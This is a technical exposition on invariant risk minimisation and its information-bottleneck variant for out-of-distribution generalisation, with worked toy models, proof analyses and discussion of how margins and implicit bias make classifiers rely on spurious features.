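Ahuja and colleagues show the problem with an example that they adapted from *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* by Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020). The invariant feature $x_{inv}$ is a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and the label equals it. The spurious feature $x_{spu}$ is also a bit, and agrees with the invariant one with probability $p^e$, which is above one half. The training environments differ only in $p^e$. Consider the classifiers that assign class 1 when

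$$w_{inv}\,x_{inv} + w_{spu}\,x_{spu} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}(w_{inv} + w_{spu}).$$

At the input $(1,1)$ the left side exceeds the threshold by $\frac{1}{2}(w_{inv}+w_{spu})$, and at $(1,0)$ by $\frac{1}{2}(w_{inv}-w_{spu})$. At $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ it falls short by the same amounts, respectively. A classifier is therefore right on all four inputs whenever $w_{inv} > |w_{spu}|$. The classifier in the table relies heavily on the spurious bit, with weights of 1 and 0.9, which give a threshold of 0.95.

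| Input $(x_{inv}, x_{spu})$ | Probability in training | True class | Score | Assigned class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | $p^e/2$ | 1 | 1.9 | 1 |
| $(1,0)$ | $(1-p^e)/2$ | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| $(0,1)$ | $(1-p^e)/2$ | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| $(0,0)$ | $p^e/2$ | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| New input $(1,-1)$ | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The classifier makes no errors in any training environment, so it is optimal in each one, as the IRM constraint requires. The same is true of every classifier with $w_{inv} > |w_{spu}|$. Further environments would change the proportions of the four inputs without adding a fifth, so even infinitely many would not rule out any of these classifiers.

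In regression, the numerical labels again determine the weights. An exact fit must output 0 at both $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so the spurious weight must be zero.

In this example, the gradient penalty in IRMv1 is no stricter than the constraint. Multiplying the weights and the threshold by 200 changes no prediction, and the outputs, measured from the threshold, become 10 or 190 in size, always on the correct side. With $p^e = 0.9$, the cross-entropy loss is about 0.000005 and the squared gradient about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. Larger multiples reduce both further, so a classifier that depends on the spurious bit can bring the whole IRMv1 objective arbitrarily close to zero.

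Nothing goes wrong as long as both bits keep their training values. All four combinations occur in training, so a test environment may even reverse the correlation, with the spurious bit always disagreeing with the label, and the classifier in the table will still make no errors. It would get every cow on sand right. The usual story of a background that changes sides is therefore not enough to produce a failure in this example. (It would be enough if the bits always agreed in training. Then only $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ would occur, and a classifier that used the spurious bit alone would fit them.)

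The failure requires a new value of the spurious feature. At $(1,-1)$ the score is 0.1, well below the threshold, so an environment that always produces this input gives an error rate of 100%. A smaller spurious weight tolerates more change but not unlimited change. With an invariant weight of 1 and a spurious weight of $r > 0$, the classifier misclassifies $(1,-k)$ once

$$k > \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{r} - 1\right).$$

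This limit is 4.5 for $r = 0.1$ and 49.5 for $r = 0.01$, but only a spurious weight of zero is safe against every value.

### A small spurious weight fits inside the margin

The general theorem uses the classification model from the impossibility result. The invariant features are bounded, satisfy support overlap, and are strictly separable with margin $c$. Every spurious feature vector in training has length at most some constant $B$.

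The proof starts from a lemma. Take any non-zero vector $\gamma$ of length at most $c/(2B)$, and add it to the true rule as a weight on the spurious features. Let $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ according to the side of the labelling hyperplane on which $z_{inv}$ lies. For every invariant value and every spurious value in the training supports,

$$y\,(w^*_{inv}\cdot z_{inv} + \gamma \cdot z_{spu}) \;\ge\; c - \|\gamma\|\,\|z_{spu}\| \;\ge\; c - \frac{c}{2} \;=\; \frac{c}{2} \;>\; 0.$$

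As with the tilted hyperplane, no training input crosses the decision boundary. If each of the two bits in the example is either $-1$ or $+1$, the threshold becomes zero and both $c$ and $B$ equal 1. The lemma then guarantees that, when the invariant weight is 1, any spurious weight up to 0.5 in size fits the training data. In fact, any size below 1 works, because the lemma's inequality is stricter than necessary.

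The modified classifier makes the same predictions as the true rule in every training environment, so its error in each is $q$, the label noise level. This is the lowest possible error, so the classifier is a solution of ERM. Because it is optimal in every environment, it also satisfies the invariance constraint and is a solution of IRM. The same reasoning applies to any classifier that minimises the average training error, so ERM and IRM have identical solutions in this model.

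What happens at test time depends on the spurious features. If the joint features satisfy support overlap, every solution of ERM and IRM generalises, including those that rely on spurious features. To see this, suppose that a classifier disagreed with the true rule on inputs with total probability $\theta$ in some training environment. Its error there would be

$$\theta(1-q) + (1-\theta)\,q \;=\; q + \theta(1-2q),$$

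which exceeds $q$ unless $\theta$ is zero. With $q = 0.1$ and $\theta = 0.05$, for example, the error would be 14%. A solution therefore agrees with the true rule wherever the training data have positive probability, and joint overlap keeps every test input inside that region.

However, any classifier that gives weight to the spurious features fails if those features can take new values. For any input, moving a spurious feature with non-zero weight far enough in one direction makes the score cross zero, while the true class stays the same because the invariant features have not changed. An environment that always produces the resulting input gives an error of $1-q$. By the lemma, ERM and IRM both have solutions with such weights, so neither method guarantees OOD generalisation. Solutions that give the spurious features no weight succeed even if their hyperplane differs from the true one,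 because overlap of the invariant features keeps the test data where both hyperplanes give the same classification.

Ahuja and colleagues describe this second case as a violation of support overlap for the spurious features, but their proof uses a stronger condition, that the spurious features may change arbitrarily. A small violation can be harmless. In the two-bit example, a classifier with weights 1 and 0.1 is still right for every spurious value between −4.5 and 5.5. Similarly, a shade of green that never appeared in training need not change any prediction.

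Whether solutions tie also depends on the loss and the kind of classifier. Suppose the labels in the two-bit example are noisy and a logistic model, whose probabilities rise smoothly with a linear score, minimises the cross-entropy. The model has to assign the same probability, $1-q$, to $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, which requires a spurious weight of zero. Ahuja and colleagues avoid this by allowing a classifier whose output jumps at the threshold from a probability of $q$ to $1-q$. Such a classifier matches the true probabilities in every training environment, so it also minimises the cross-entropy, with any spurious weight smaller in size than the invariant one. The result therefore extends to other losses if the classifier is flexible enough, but not to every model in common use.

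### Which solution training reaches

The main objection to the theorem is that it describes a set of optimal solutions, while a training procedure returns only one of them. If training tended to return solutions that put no weight on spurious features, the bad solutions would do no harm.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, does have tendencies of this kind. When a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, scaling up its separating weights always lowers the logistic loss, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction converges. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that this direction is the one with the largest *margin*, the distance between the boundary and the nearest training point. This happens because the nearest points come to dominate the loss as the weights grow. Researchers call a tendency that isn't written into the objective an *implicit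 bias*.

In the two-bit example this bias leads to the right answer. With the bits written as $-1$ and $+1$, the margin is

$$\frac{w_{inv} - |w_{spu}|}{\sqrt{w_{inv}^2 + w_{spu}^2}},$$

which is largest when $w_{spu} = 0$. Nagarajan and colleagues make the same observation about a version in which the spurious feature is $-\mathcal{B}$ or $+\mathcal{B}$. However large $\mathcal{B}$ is, the classifier with the largest margin ignores the feature.

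Reaching that classifier takes a very long time, as Nagarajan and colleagues showed, and Ahuja and colleagues call the training "frustratingly slow". One can work out the course of training exactly if the loss is exponential, the steps are very small and both weights start at zero. With $p$ as the average of the $p^e$ and $t$ as the training time (the step size multiplied by the number of steps),

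$$w_{inv} + w_{spu} = \ln(1 + 2pt), \qquad w_{inv} - w_{spu} = \ln\bigl(1 + 2(1-p)t\bigr).$$

For $p = 0.9$, the ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant one is 0.46 at $t = 10$, 0.17 at $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.083 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. It would fall to 0.01 only at about $t = 10^{48}$. With the bits written as $-1$ and $+1$, the classifier makes an error when the spurious value has the opposite sign and a magnitude greater than the inverse of this ratio, which is 5.8 at $t = 1{,}000$ and 12 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. Any realistic amount of training therefore leaves some dependence on the spurious bit. The information bottleneck speeds up the removal of this dependence.

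Even unlimited training would not be enough in general. Ahuja and colleagues point out that the classifier with the largest margin solves the two-bit example but is not guaranteed to work when the labels are noisy or when the learner sees a mixture of the features. Mixing alone can cause the failure. Let $u$ be the invariant bit and $v$ the spurious one, each $-1$ or $+1$ in training, and suppose the learner sees $x_1 = u$ and $x_2 = 2u + v$. The training inputs are then $(1,3)$ and $(1,1)$ in one class, and $(-1,-1)$ and $(-1,-3)$ in the other. The closest points of opposite classes are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, so the boundary with the largest margin is $x_1 + x_2 = 0$. The score $x_1 + x_2$ equals $3u + v$, so the spurious bit has a third of the weight of the invariant bit, and the classifier mislabels an input with $u = 1$ and $v = -4$.

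According to Ahuja and colleagues, penalising the size of the weights does not guarantee that a classifier ignores the spurious features either. The ideal classifier gives no weight to the hidden spurious features, but it may need all of the observed inputs to do so. A penalty that drives many weights to exactly zero acts on the observed inputs, so it may not favour that classifier.

### Margins in finite samples

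So far the training data have contained every combination that occurs with positive probability. Real training sets are finite, and with finite data the preference for large margins can itself make a classifier depend on spurious features.

Earlier explanations of why ERM uses such features mostly assumed either that the invariant features were only partially informative or that the spurious ones were simpler to learn. Nagarajan and colleagues looked for failures in tasks without these difficulties, where the invariant features determine the label exactly and have the same distribution in every environment. The spurious feature takes two values in training, is independent of the invariant features within each class, and is not mixed with them in the learner's input.

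For one experiment they divided handwritten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. They passed each image through a fixed random transformation with enough outputs to make the classes linearly separable, and added one more input to represent a background colour. In the test data the colour always indicated the wrong class. As they raised the correlation between colour and class in training from none to perfect, the test accuracy of the largest-margin classifier steadily declined. The four-point example would have suggested no decline until the correlation was perfect.

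They attribute the failure to two kinds of imbalance that a spurious correlation creates in the data. A geometric imbalance affects even the maximum-margin classifier, and a statistical imbalance affects gradient descent that stops after a finite time. They show that these classifiers do not rely on the spurious feature in easy tasks of this kind that have neither imbalance.

Puli and colleagues explain the geometric side with a model in which each input consists of a spurious feature, an invariant feature and many features of pure noise:

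$$x = (B z,\; y,\; \delta), \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The label $y$ is $-1$ or $+1$ and appears directly as the second input, so a perfect classifier exists. The spurious sign $z$ agrees with $y$ with probability 0.9 in training and 0.1 in the test data, and the number $B$ makes it larger than the invariant feature. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs and $B = 10$ classified every training example correctly but less than 40% of the test examples. Training for 50,000 passes through the data did not raise test accuracy above chance. The final training loss was around $10^{-9}$, so the optimisation had not got stuck.

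Maximising the margin can often favour the spurious feature. Among weight vectors that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, the shortest has the largest margin. Relying on the invariant feature alone requires a weight of 1, and hence a squared length of 1. Using the spurious feature can often give a shorter vector, because the feature's larger scale means that a smaller weight is enough. The classifier can memorise the few training examples where the spurious feature disagrees with the label through their noise.

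For example, a training set might have 10,000 examples, 3,000 noise features and $B = 10$, with the spurious feature disagreeing with the label in 10 examples. A spurious weight of 0.2 gives those ten a score of 2 on the wrong side and the others a score of 2 on the correct side. The weights on the noise can then be set to 0.0012 times the sum of the ten examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. This moves each of the ten scores by about 3.6, to roughly 1.6 on the correct side, and shifts every other score by a random amount of only about 0.2. All the scores are then very likely to exceed 1 on the correct side, yet the squared length of the weights is only about 0.08. On a new example where the spurious feature disagrees with the label, the memorised noise does not help, and the score is about 2 on the wrong side.

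Puli and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $k$ the number of them that disagree, and $d$ the number of inputs. If $n$ is large enough, $k$ is below $n/10$, and

$$d \ge C_1 k \log(3n), \qquad B > C_2\sqrt{d/k}$$

for certain constants $C_1$ and $C_2$, then with probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$ the classifier with the largest margin depends more on the spurious feature than on the invariant one. Its accuracy on new examples that disagree is at most 50%. The conditions can hold even when $d$ is smaller than $n$, so the failure does not require a model with more weights than training examples.

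In both studies, every combination of spurious value and label that appears when the correlation is reversed was also possible in training. By the theorem of Ahuja and colleagues, a classifier with the lowest possible risk under joint overlap should therefore succeed. The trained classifiers fail because they make no errors on the training sample but many on the distribution it came from. So although gradient descent may eventually avoid the bad solutions in a simple example, with finite data it can also fail where the theorem guarantees success.

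If the preference for large margins causes the reliance on spurious features, a different preference should help. Puli and colleagues prove that, in their model, a linear classifier puts all its weight on the invariant feature if $d$ is smaller than $n$ and every training example has the same positive margin $b$. Requiring equal margins turns the task into a regression, because the output must equal $by$ for every example, and regression determines the weights. In practice, they use losses that fall as the margin rises to a chosen level and increase beyond it. These losses reduced the dependence on spurious features in several image and language tasks without needing labels for the spurious feature in the training data.

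*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) suggests that margins are only part of the explanation. It studies networks through the neural tangent kernel, which approximates training a network as training a linear model with fixed features. Each feature has an eigenvalue, and features with larger eigenvalues are learned faster. Spurious features from the heavier clusters in the data have larger eigenvalues, and they can dominate the decision boundary even when the loss controls the margin.

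*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) also analyses a small nonlinear network trained by stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random part of the data at each step. The true label depends on whether two bits differ, a rule that no linear boundary can express, while the spurious feature is linear. The two compete during training, and the spurious feature eventually suppresses the true rule if its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. Step size may also matter. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) links large steps to less dependence on spurious features.

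### The effect of an extra linear layer

Deng and Jia compared two models to separate the effect of training from the set of optimal solutions. They used artificial cow and camel data in which the invariant features are about a hundred times smaller than the spurious ones. One model applied a linear classifier directly to the input. The other first multiplied the input by a learned square matrix and then applied a linear classifier. The extra layer adds no new classifiers, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear. The table gives the range of average test errors for ERM with one, three and six training environments, with and without mixing of the features.

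| Spurious correlation in training | Label noise | Error with the extra layer | Error without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | None | 0.45 to 0.50 | 0.44 to 0.50 |
| Imperfect | None | 0.00 | 0.45 to 0.50 |
| Imperfect | 5% | 0.05 | 0.45 to 0.50 |

When the correlation is imperfect, the extra layer reduces ERM's error from close to that of random guessing to the lowest possible. IRM's results are almost the same. Without label noise, its error is between 0.45 and 0.50 with the plain classifier, and 0.00 with the extra layer in all but one setting, where it is 0.04.

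The theorem applies equally to both models because they can represent the same classifiers and therefore have the same optimal ones. The difference must come from training. Deng and Jia attribute it to an inductive bias of the network but do not identify its cause. One possible explanation is that small features produce small gradients, so a plain linear classifier learns to use them slowly, and adding a second layer changes how fast training proceeds in different directions. They did not test this explanation.

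When the correlation is perfect, the extra layer makes no difference to ERM. The spurious features then separate the classes on their own, with a much larger margin than the invariant features. With an imperfect correlation, however, a change that doesn't affect the optimal solutions can eliminate the ERM error, so a high error on these data is weak evidence for the theorem.

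## How the information bottleneck was added to invariant risk minimisation

When the invariant features are fully informative, many classifiers do equally well on IRM's training objective, and some of them rely on spurious features. Among these equally good classifiers, Ahuja and colleagues choose those whose output has the lowest entropy. They prove that in their linear model this removes the spurious features, if those features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus independent noise. Because entropy is hard to minimise directly, their experiments penalise variance instead, which the proof does not cover.

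### Three small models

In the two-bit model, let the two bits agree with probability $p = 0.9$. A representation that keeps both bits has an entropy of 1.47 bits, of which one bit comes from the invariant feature and 0.47 from whether the spurious feature agrees with it. The invariant bit alone has an entropy of one bit and gives no errors, while the spurious bit alone has the same entropy but gives an error of 10%. The invariant bit is therefore the error-free representation with the lowest entropy, and finding it requires only one environment and no invariance constraint.

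The relevant entropy is that of the score, before the threshold turns it into a class. With weights of 1 and 0.9, the score takes four values and has an entropy of 1.47 bits, while with weights of 1 and 0 it takes two values and has an entropy of one bit. Both classifiers assign the same classes in training, so the entropy of the assigned class is one bit for both and cannot be used to distinguish them.

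Compression can also select the wrong feature. Suppose that the label is the exclusive or (XOR) of two fair invariant bits, and that noise flips it with probability $q = 25\%$. A spurious bit copies the noisy label, with an error rate of 10% in one training environment and 20% in the other. The spurious bit has lower entropy than the invariant bits (one bit rather than two) and predicts the label with a lower average error (15% rather than 25%).

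The invariance constraint excludes the spurious bit here because, when that bit is 1, the label is 1 with probability 90% in one environment and 80% in the other, so no single set of predicted probabilities is best in both. This exclusion depends on using a loss that takes probabilities into account, such as the cross-entropy. Under the 0-1 loss, copying the spurious bit would be the best rule in both environments, and the constraint would allow it.

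A third model needs both principles. The label now equals a single fair invariant bit, except that noise flips the label 25% of the time. Spurious bit $A$ matches the invariant bit 90% of the time. Spurious bit $B$ matches the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other.

| Bits kept | Average entropy | Average error | Satisfies invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant bit | 1.00 | 25% | Yes |
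| Invariant bit and $A$ | 1.47 | 25% | Yes |
| $A$ | 1.00 | 30% | Yes |
| $B$ | 1.00 | 15% | No |
| Invariant bit and $B$ | 1.91 | 15% | No |
| None | 0.00 | 50% | Yes |

IRM excludes every representation that contains $B$, but it allows $A$ alongside the invariant bit. Compression without the invariance constraint would select $B$. The invariant bit has lower entropy than any other invariant representation whose error is at most 25%.

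### The objective and its guarantee

The objective of IB-IRM follows this recipe. Let $h^i$ be the entropy of the output in training environment $i$, and $r^{th}$ a threshold on the average risk. The method solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} h^i(w\cdot\Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R^i(w\cdot\Phi) \le r^{th}, \quad R^i(w\cdot\Phi) = \min_u R^i(u\cdot\Phi)\ \text{ for every } i.$$

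Removing the last constraint, which comes from IRM, gives IB-ERM. Information bottleneck methods for neural networks usually compress a hidden layer, but Ahuja and colleagues compress the final output because this simplifies the linear analysis.

The main guarantee, Theorem 4 in their paper, has a part on classification and a part on regression. The classification part uses the linear model with fully informative features, the 0-1 loss and a threshold of exactly $q$, the rate at which noise flips the labels. The invariant features are bounded, strictly separable and satisfy support overlap. The new assumption concerns the spurious features, which in every training environment must follow

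$$Z^e_{spu} \leftarrow A Z^e_{inv} + W^e,$$

where $A$ is now a fixed matrix and $W^e$ is bounded noise with mean zero, independent of the invariant features. The distribution of the noise may differ between environments. At test time the spurious features may do anything. Under these conditions, every solution of IB-IRM and of IB-ERM has the lowest possible worst-case error, while ERM and IRM also have solutions that fail.

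The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a solution gives the spurious features a non-zero weight $\tilde w_{spu}$. Substituting the equation for $Z^e_{spu}$ splits its score into a part that depends on the invariant features and a part that is pure noise:

$$\tilde w_{inv}\cdot Z^e_{inv} + \tilde w_{spu}\cdot Z^e_{spu} = v\cdot Z^e_{inv} + \tilde w_{spu}\cdot W^e, \qquad v = \tilde w_{inv} + A^{\top}\tilde w_{spu}.$$

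A classifier with the score $v \cdot Z^e_{inv}$ is just as accurate in training as this one, and its output has strictly lower entropy.

Dropping the noise does not reduce accuracy in training. No classifier has an error below $q$ in any environment, so an average of $q$ means an error of exactly $q$ in each, and the solution agrees with the true rule on the training data. Suppose $z$ is a value of the invariant features on the positive side of the labelling hyperplane. Because the noise is independent of the features, every noise value can occur with $z$, and the score is zero or more for all of them. The noise has mean zero, so averaging the score over it gives $v \cdot z \ge 0$. The same argument on the negative side gives $v \cdot z < 0$. The second classifier, which drops the noise, therefore predicts the same classes in training. It also satisfies the invariance constraint, since an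 error of $q$ is optimal in every environment, which is why IB-ERM succeeds here without imposing the constraint.

The entropy step uses independence again. For independent variables $U$ and $V$,

$$h(U+V) \ge h(U+V \mid V) = h(U),$$

with equality only if the sum $U+V$ is independent of $V$. Boundedness rules out equality. When the sum is close to its largest possible value, $V$ must be close to its own largest value, so the sum carries information about $V$ unless $V$ is constant. With $U = v\cdot Z^e_{inv}$ and $V = \tilde w_{spu}\cdot W^e$, dropping the noise strictly lowers the entropy. The original classifier was therefore not a solution, and every solution must have $\tilde w_{spu} = 0$.

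The argument uses support overlap only in its last step. By then, a solution depends only on the invariant features and agrees with the true rule throughout their training support. Overlap keeps the test values of these features inside that support, so the error is $q$ in every test environment. (For continuous features, the solution and the true rule can disagree on a set of probability zero, but that set also has probability zero under a continuous test distribution.) Ahuja and colleagues need strict separability to show that ERM and IRM fail, but not to show that the two new methods succeed.

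To see how the proof works, suppose the invariant feature is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability, and the spurious feature equals it plus noise of $-0.5$ or $+0.5$. A classifier that uses only the spurious feature makes no errors in training, and its score takes four equally likely values, so its entropy is two bits. The proof replaces the spurious feature with its predictable part, which is the invariant feature, and the entropy falls to one bit. Deleting the spurious weight without this replacement would leave no classifier. The new classifier is right on a test input with an invariant value of 1 and a spurious value of $-3$, which the original classifier gets wrong.

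The version of the theorem for discrete features has a small gap. It requires each component of the noise to take at least two values, but this allows two components to be equal at all times. Their difference is then zero, so a classifier can use the difference between the two corresponding spurious features without increasing entropy. The proof needs every weighted combination of the noise components to vary, as it does when the noise vector has a density.

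The assumption about $Z^e_{spu}$ is restrictive. Even the two-bit model violates it, because the size and sign of the deviation depend on the value of the invariant bit. The theorem therefore does not apply to that model, although computing the entropies directly still gives the right answer.

The assumption also makes the task easier for ordinary training than the theorem suggests. Cross-entropy is a strictly convex function of a linear score, so adding independent, mean-zero noise to the score raises the expected loss. If the labels are noisy enough for the loss to have a minimum, the linear model that minimises the average cross-entropy therefore has $\tilde w_{spu} = 0$ without any bottleneck, though it may still misplace the boundary between the classes. The failure of ERM in the theorem depends on the 0-1 loss, under which all classifiers that predict the right classes on the training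 data have the same loss.

### Partially informative features

The regression part of Theorem 4 covers the linear regression model when the spurious features are correlated with the label noise in at least one training environment. With more than $2d$ environments in linear general position, IRM and IB-IRM succeed while ERM and IB-ERM fail. The proof is short because only two predictors satisfy the invariance constraint, the one that uses the true coefficients and the one that always predicts zero. The risk threshold excludes the zero predictor only if the threshold is strictly below the variance of the label. The theorem as stated also allows equality, in which case the zero predictor would qualify and have the lowest entropy.

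In this case, only one predictor is left before the bottleneck is applied, so the result shows only that adding the bottleneck does no harm. Without the invariance constraint, the bottleneck can exclude the causal predictor. In the earlier regression example, where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, the causal predictor has an average squared error of 15 and an output variance of 15. The predictor $0.295\,X_2$ has the same average error but an output variance of about 2.7, so IB-ERM with a threshold of 15 would reject the causal predictor.

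For classification with partially informative features, Ahuja and colleagues generalise the third small model in their appendix. The invariant features are several bits whose distribution never changes, and the label is a noisy linear threshold function of them. Some spurious bits copy the label with an error rate that differs between environments, and others copy the invariant bits with a fixed error rate. The learner observes all the bits unmixed, selects a subset and can apply any classifier to it. If the subset contains a copy of the label, the label's probabilities given the subset differ between environments, so the invariance constraint excludes it. Copies of the invariant bits satisfy the constraint, but they add entropy without reducing the cross-entropy, so IB-IRM drops them, while IRM may keep them.

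| Task | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, fully informative features | No guarantee | No guarantee | Guarantee | Guarantee |
| Regression, partially informative features | No guarantee | Guarantee | No guarantee | Guarantee |
| Classification, partially informative features | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee | Guarantee |

Ahuja and colleagues recommend IB-IRM when the kind of task is unknown, because it is the only method with a guarantee in every row. However, the rows are based on quite different models, and the model for the last row assumes that the learner can pick out the original features one by one.

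All the guarantees also depend on the threshold. In classification with fully informative features, it must equal $q$, which a learner does not know in advance. No classifier can meet a threshold below $q$, and a threshold above $q$ lets the method trade accuracy for compression. In the third small model, $A$ ties with the invariant bit at a threshold of 30%, and the method selects the empty representation at 50%. With unlimited data, the learner could find $q$ by running ERM first, since $q$ is the lowest training error that any classifier can reach. This does not work for partially informative features. In the third model, ERM reaches an error of 15% by using $B$, below the 25% that the invariant bit allows. Estimating $q$ this way is also unreliable with limited data, because a flexible network can memorise noisy labels and reach a training error near zero.

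### From entropy to variance

To obtain a loss that gradient descent can minimise, Ahuja and colleagues turn the constraints into penalties. For invariance they use the gradient penalty from IRMv1. They then replace the entropy in three steps:

1. The average entropy within the environments is at most the entropy of the pooled output, $h(\Phi)$, because conditioning on the environment cannot raise entropy.
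2. Among all continuous variables with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest differential entropy. In bits,

$$h(\Phi) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\bigl(2\pi e\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)\bigr).$$

3. The right-hand side rises with the variance, so they penalise the variance itself.

The result is

$$\min_\Phi \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\left\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1.0} R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\right\|^2 + \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)\right].$$

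Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives the trainable form of IB-ERM.

The Gaussian bound can be very loose for a classifier, whose outputs tend to form one cluster for each class. Suppose the outputs are uniform on two intervals of width 0.02, centred on $-1$ and $+1$. Their differential entropy is about $-4.6$ bits, but their variance is 1, which gives a bound of 2.05 bits. Most of that variance comes from the distance between the classes, which a classifier needs.

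Variance and entropy can also rank classifiers in opposite orders. In the two-bit model, with the bits written as $-1$ and $+1$ and $p = 0.9$, the variance of the score is

$$w_{inv}^2 + w_{spu}^2 + 1.6\,w_{inv}w_{spu}.$$

The variance of the score is 1 when the weights on the invariant and spurious bits are 1 and 0, but only 0.36 when they are 1 and $-0.8$. Both pairs classify the training data perfectly. The pair with the smaller variance relies heavily on the spurious bit and has the higher entropy, at 1.47 bits. Shannon entropy is hard to minimise in practice because it depends on which inputs get different scores, not on how much the scores differ. A spurious weight of 0.000001 adds the same 0.47 bits as one of 0.9, so the entropy has no gradient that would help gradient descent shrink the weight.

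What matters in training is how the variance acts together with the loss. Let $x = w_{inv} + w_{spu}$ be the margin on inputs where the two bits agree, and $y = w_{inv} - w_{spu}$ the margin where they disagree. For a loss $\ell$ that depends on the margin, the objective of IB-ERM in this model is

$$p\left[\ell(x) + \gamma x^2\right] + (1-p)\left[\ell(y) + \gamma y^2\right].$$

The two brackets contain the same function, so for any convex loss they have the same minimum. At the optimum, $x = y$, so the spurious weight is zero. The penalty works by stopping the margins from growing beyond a certain size. The losses that Puli and colleagues used against spurious features also limit the margins.

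An ordinary penalty on the squared weights does not have this effect. It adds $\frac{\gamma}{2}(x^2+y^2)$, which penalises both margins equally, even though inputs where the bits agree are nine times as common as inputs where they disagree. With the exponential loss and $\gamma = 0.58$, the optimal spurious weight is about 67% of the invariant one.

Theorem 5 of the 2021 paper compares the speed of training with and without the variance penalty. It assumes the exponential loss and very small steps. With the penalty, the weights converge to a finite point at which the spurious weight is zero. The ratio of the spurious to the invariant weight falls to $\epsilon$ within a time of at most

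$$\frac{W_0\left(\frac{1}{2\gamma}\right)}{2(1-p)\,\epsilon},$$

where $W_0$ is the Lambert function, defined by $W_0(a)\,e^{W_0(a)} = a$ for positive $a$. For $p = 0.9$, $\gamma = 0.58$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the bound is a training time of about 2,575. The ratio for IB-ERM is then at most 0.001, compared with at least 0.09 for ERM.

These figures understate the difference. If both weights start at zero, solving the same equations numerically gives a ratio of 0.001 for IB-ERM at a time of about 17, when the ratio for ERM is still about 0.40. At a time of 2,575, the exact ratio for ERM is 0.15. The theorem covers only the two-bit model and leaves out the gradient penalty. Ahuja and colleagues did not analyse how fast training converges with both penalties.

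### The problem of scale

Scaling all the weights down lowers the differential entropy without changing the 0-1 loss. To guard against this, Ahuja and colleagues took the idea of adding noise from *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (Kirsch, Lyle and Gal, 2020), a study of practical substitutes for information bottleneck objectives. Kirsch and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the representation. The noise has a variance of $1/(2\pi e)$ and therefore an entropy of zero, so the entropy of the noisy representation cannot fall below zero.

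In their method, the classifier also receives the noisy representation. Shrinking the representation makes the noise larger relative to the signal, which worsens predictions. Kirsch and colleagues show this in a small experiment. With noise, the training error rose as the entropy approached zero. Without noise, they could lower the entropy to the limit of the computer's numerical precision without affecting the training error.

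Ahuja and colleagues add noise when they compute the entropy but not when they compute the error, so shrinking the weights still does not reduce accuracy. To address this, they require in the appendix that the norms of the representation and the classifier stay above fixed positive values. However, they do not check in their proof that the competing classifier, which lacks the noise term, meets this requirement, and it can fail to do so.

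For example, let the invariant feature be uniform on the intervals from $-2$ to $-1$ and from 1 to 2. Let the spurious feature equal it plus uniform noise $W$ between $-0.01$ and 0.01. The learner sees both features directly, and the vector of weights must have a length of at least 1. Weights of 1 and 0 give an output with a differential entropy of 1 bit. Weights of 0.75 and $-0.7$ have a length of about 1.03 and give the score

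$$0.75\,Z_{inv} - 0.7\,(Z_{inv} + W) = 0.05\,Z_{inv} - 0.7\,W.$$

The first term is at least 0.05 in size and the second at most 0.007, so every training input gets the right class. The entropy of this score is below $-2.9$ bits, while any classifier that ignores the spurious feature has an entropy of at least 1 bit, so every solution relies on that feature. Adding a little noise before computing the entropy, say uniform between $-0.1$ and 0.1, does not change which entropy is lower. Dropping the noise from the score, as in the proof, leaves weights of 0.05 and 0, and that weight vector is too short to be allowed. When the invariant feature is 1, a spurious value of 1.1 is enough to cause an error.

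The continuous version of the theorem therefore does not hold with this restriction on the weights. It would hold if the outputs were restricted so that every training score had an absolute value of at least 1. Averaging over the noise then shows that $v \cdot z$ also has an absolute value of at least 1, so the competing classifier meets the restriction and the rest of the proof holds. The discrete version does not have this problem, because rescaling does not change Shannon entropy.

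In the trainable loss, shrinking a correct classifier's outputs towards zero raises the cross-entropy, so the balance between the cross-entropy and the variance penalty depends on $\gamma$. Ahuja and colleagues defend the variance penalty by citing Kirsch and colleagues' experiments on image datasets and their own results, including a network in which they compressed a layer of 256 units. The experiments by Kirsch and colleagues support using the variance penalty for compression, but they do not test whether it removes spurious features.

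### Labels that the input determines

A further objection concerns the information bottleneck itself. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, studied the case in which the input fully determines the label, as it does in the classification model when $q = 0$. They put $\beta$ on the compression term, so that the method maximises

$$I(Y;T) - \beta\, I(X;T)$$

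over compressed representations $T$. One would expect a larger $\beta$ to give a more compressed representation. Instead, for every $\beta$ between 0 and 1, an exact copy of the label is optimal. No other representation can do better, because $T$ cannot contain more information about the label than about the input, and a copy of the label contains all the label information and nothing else.

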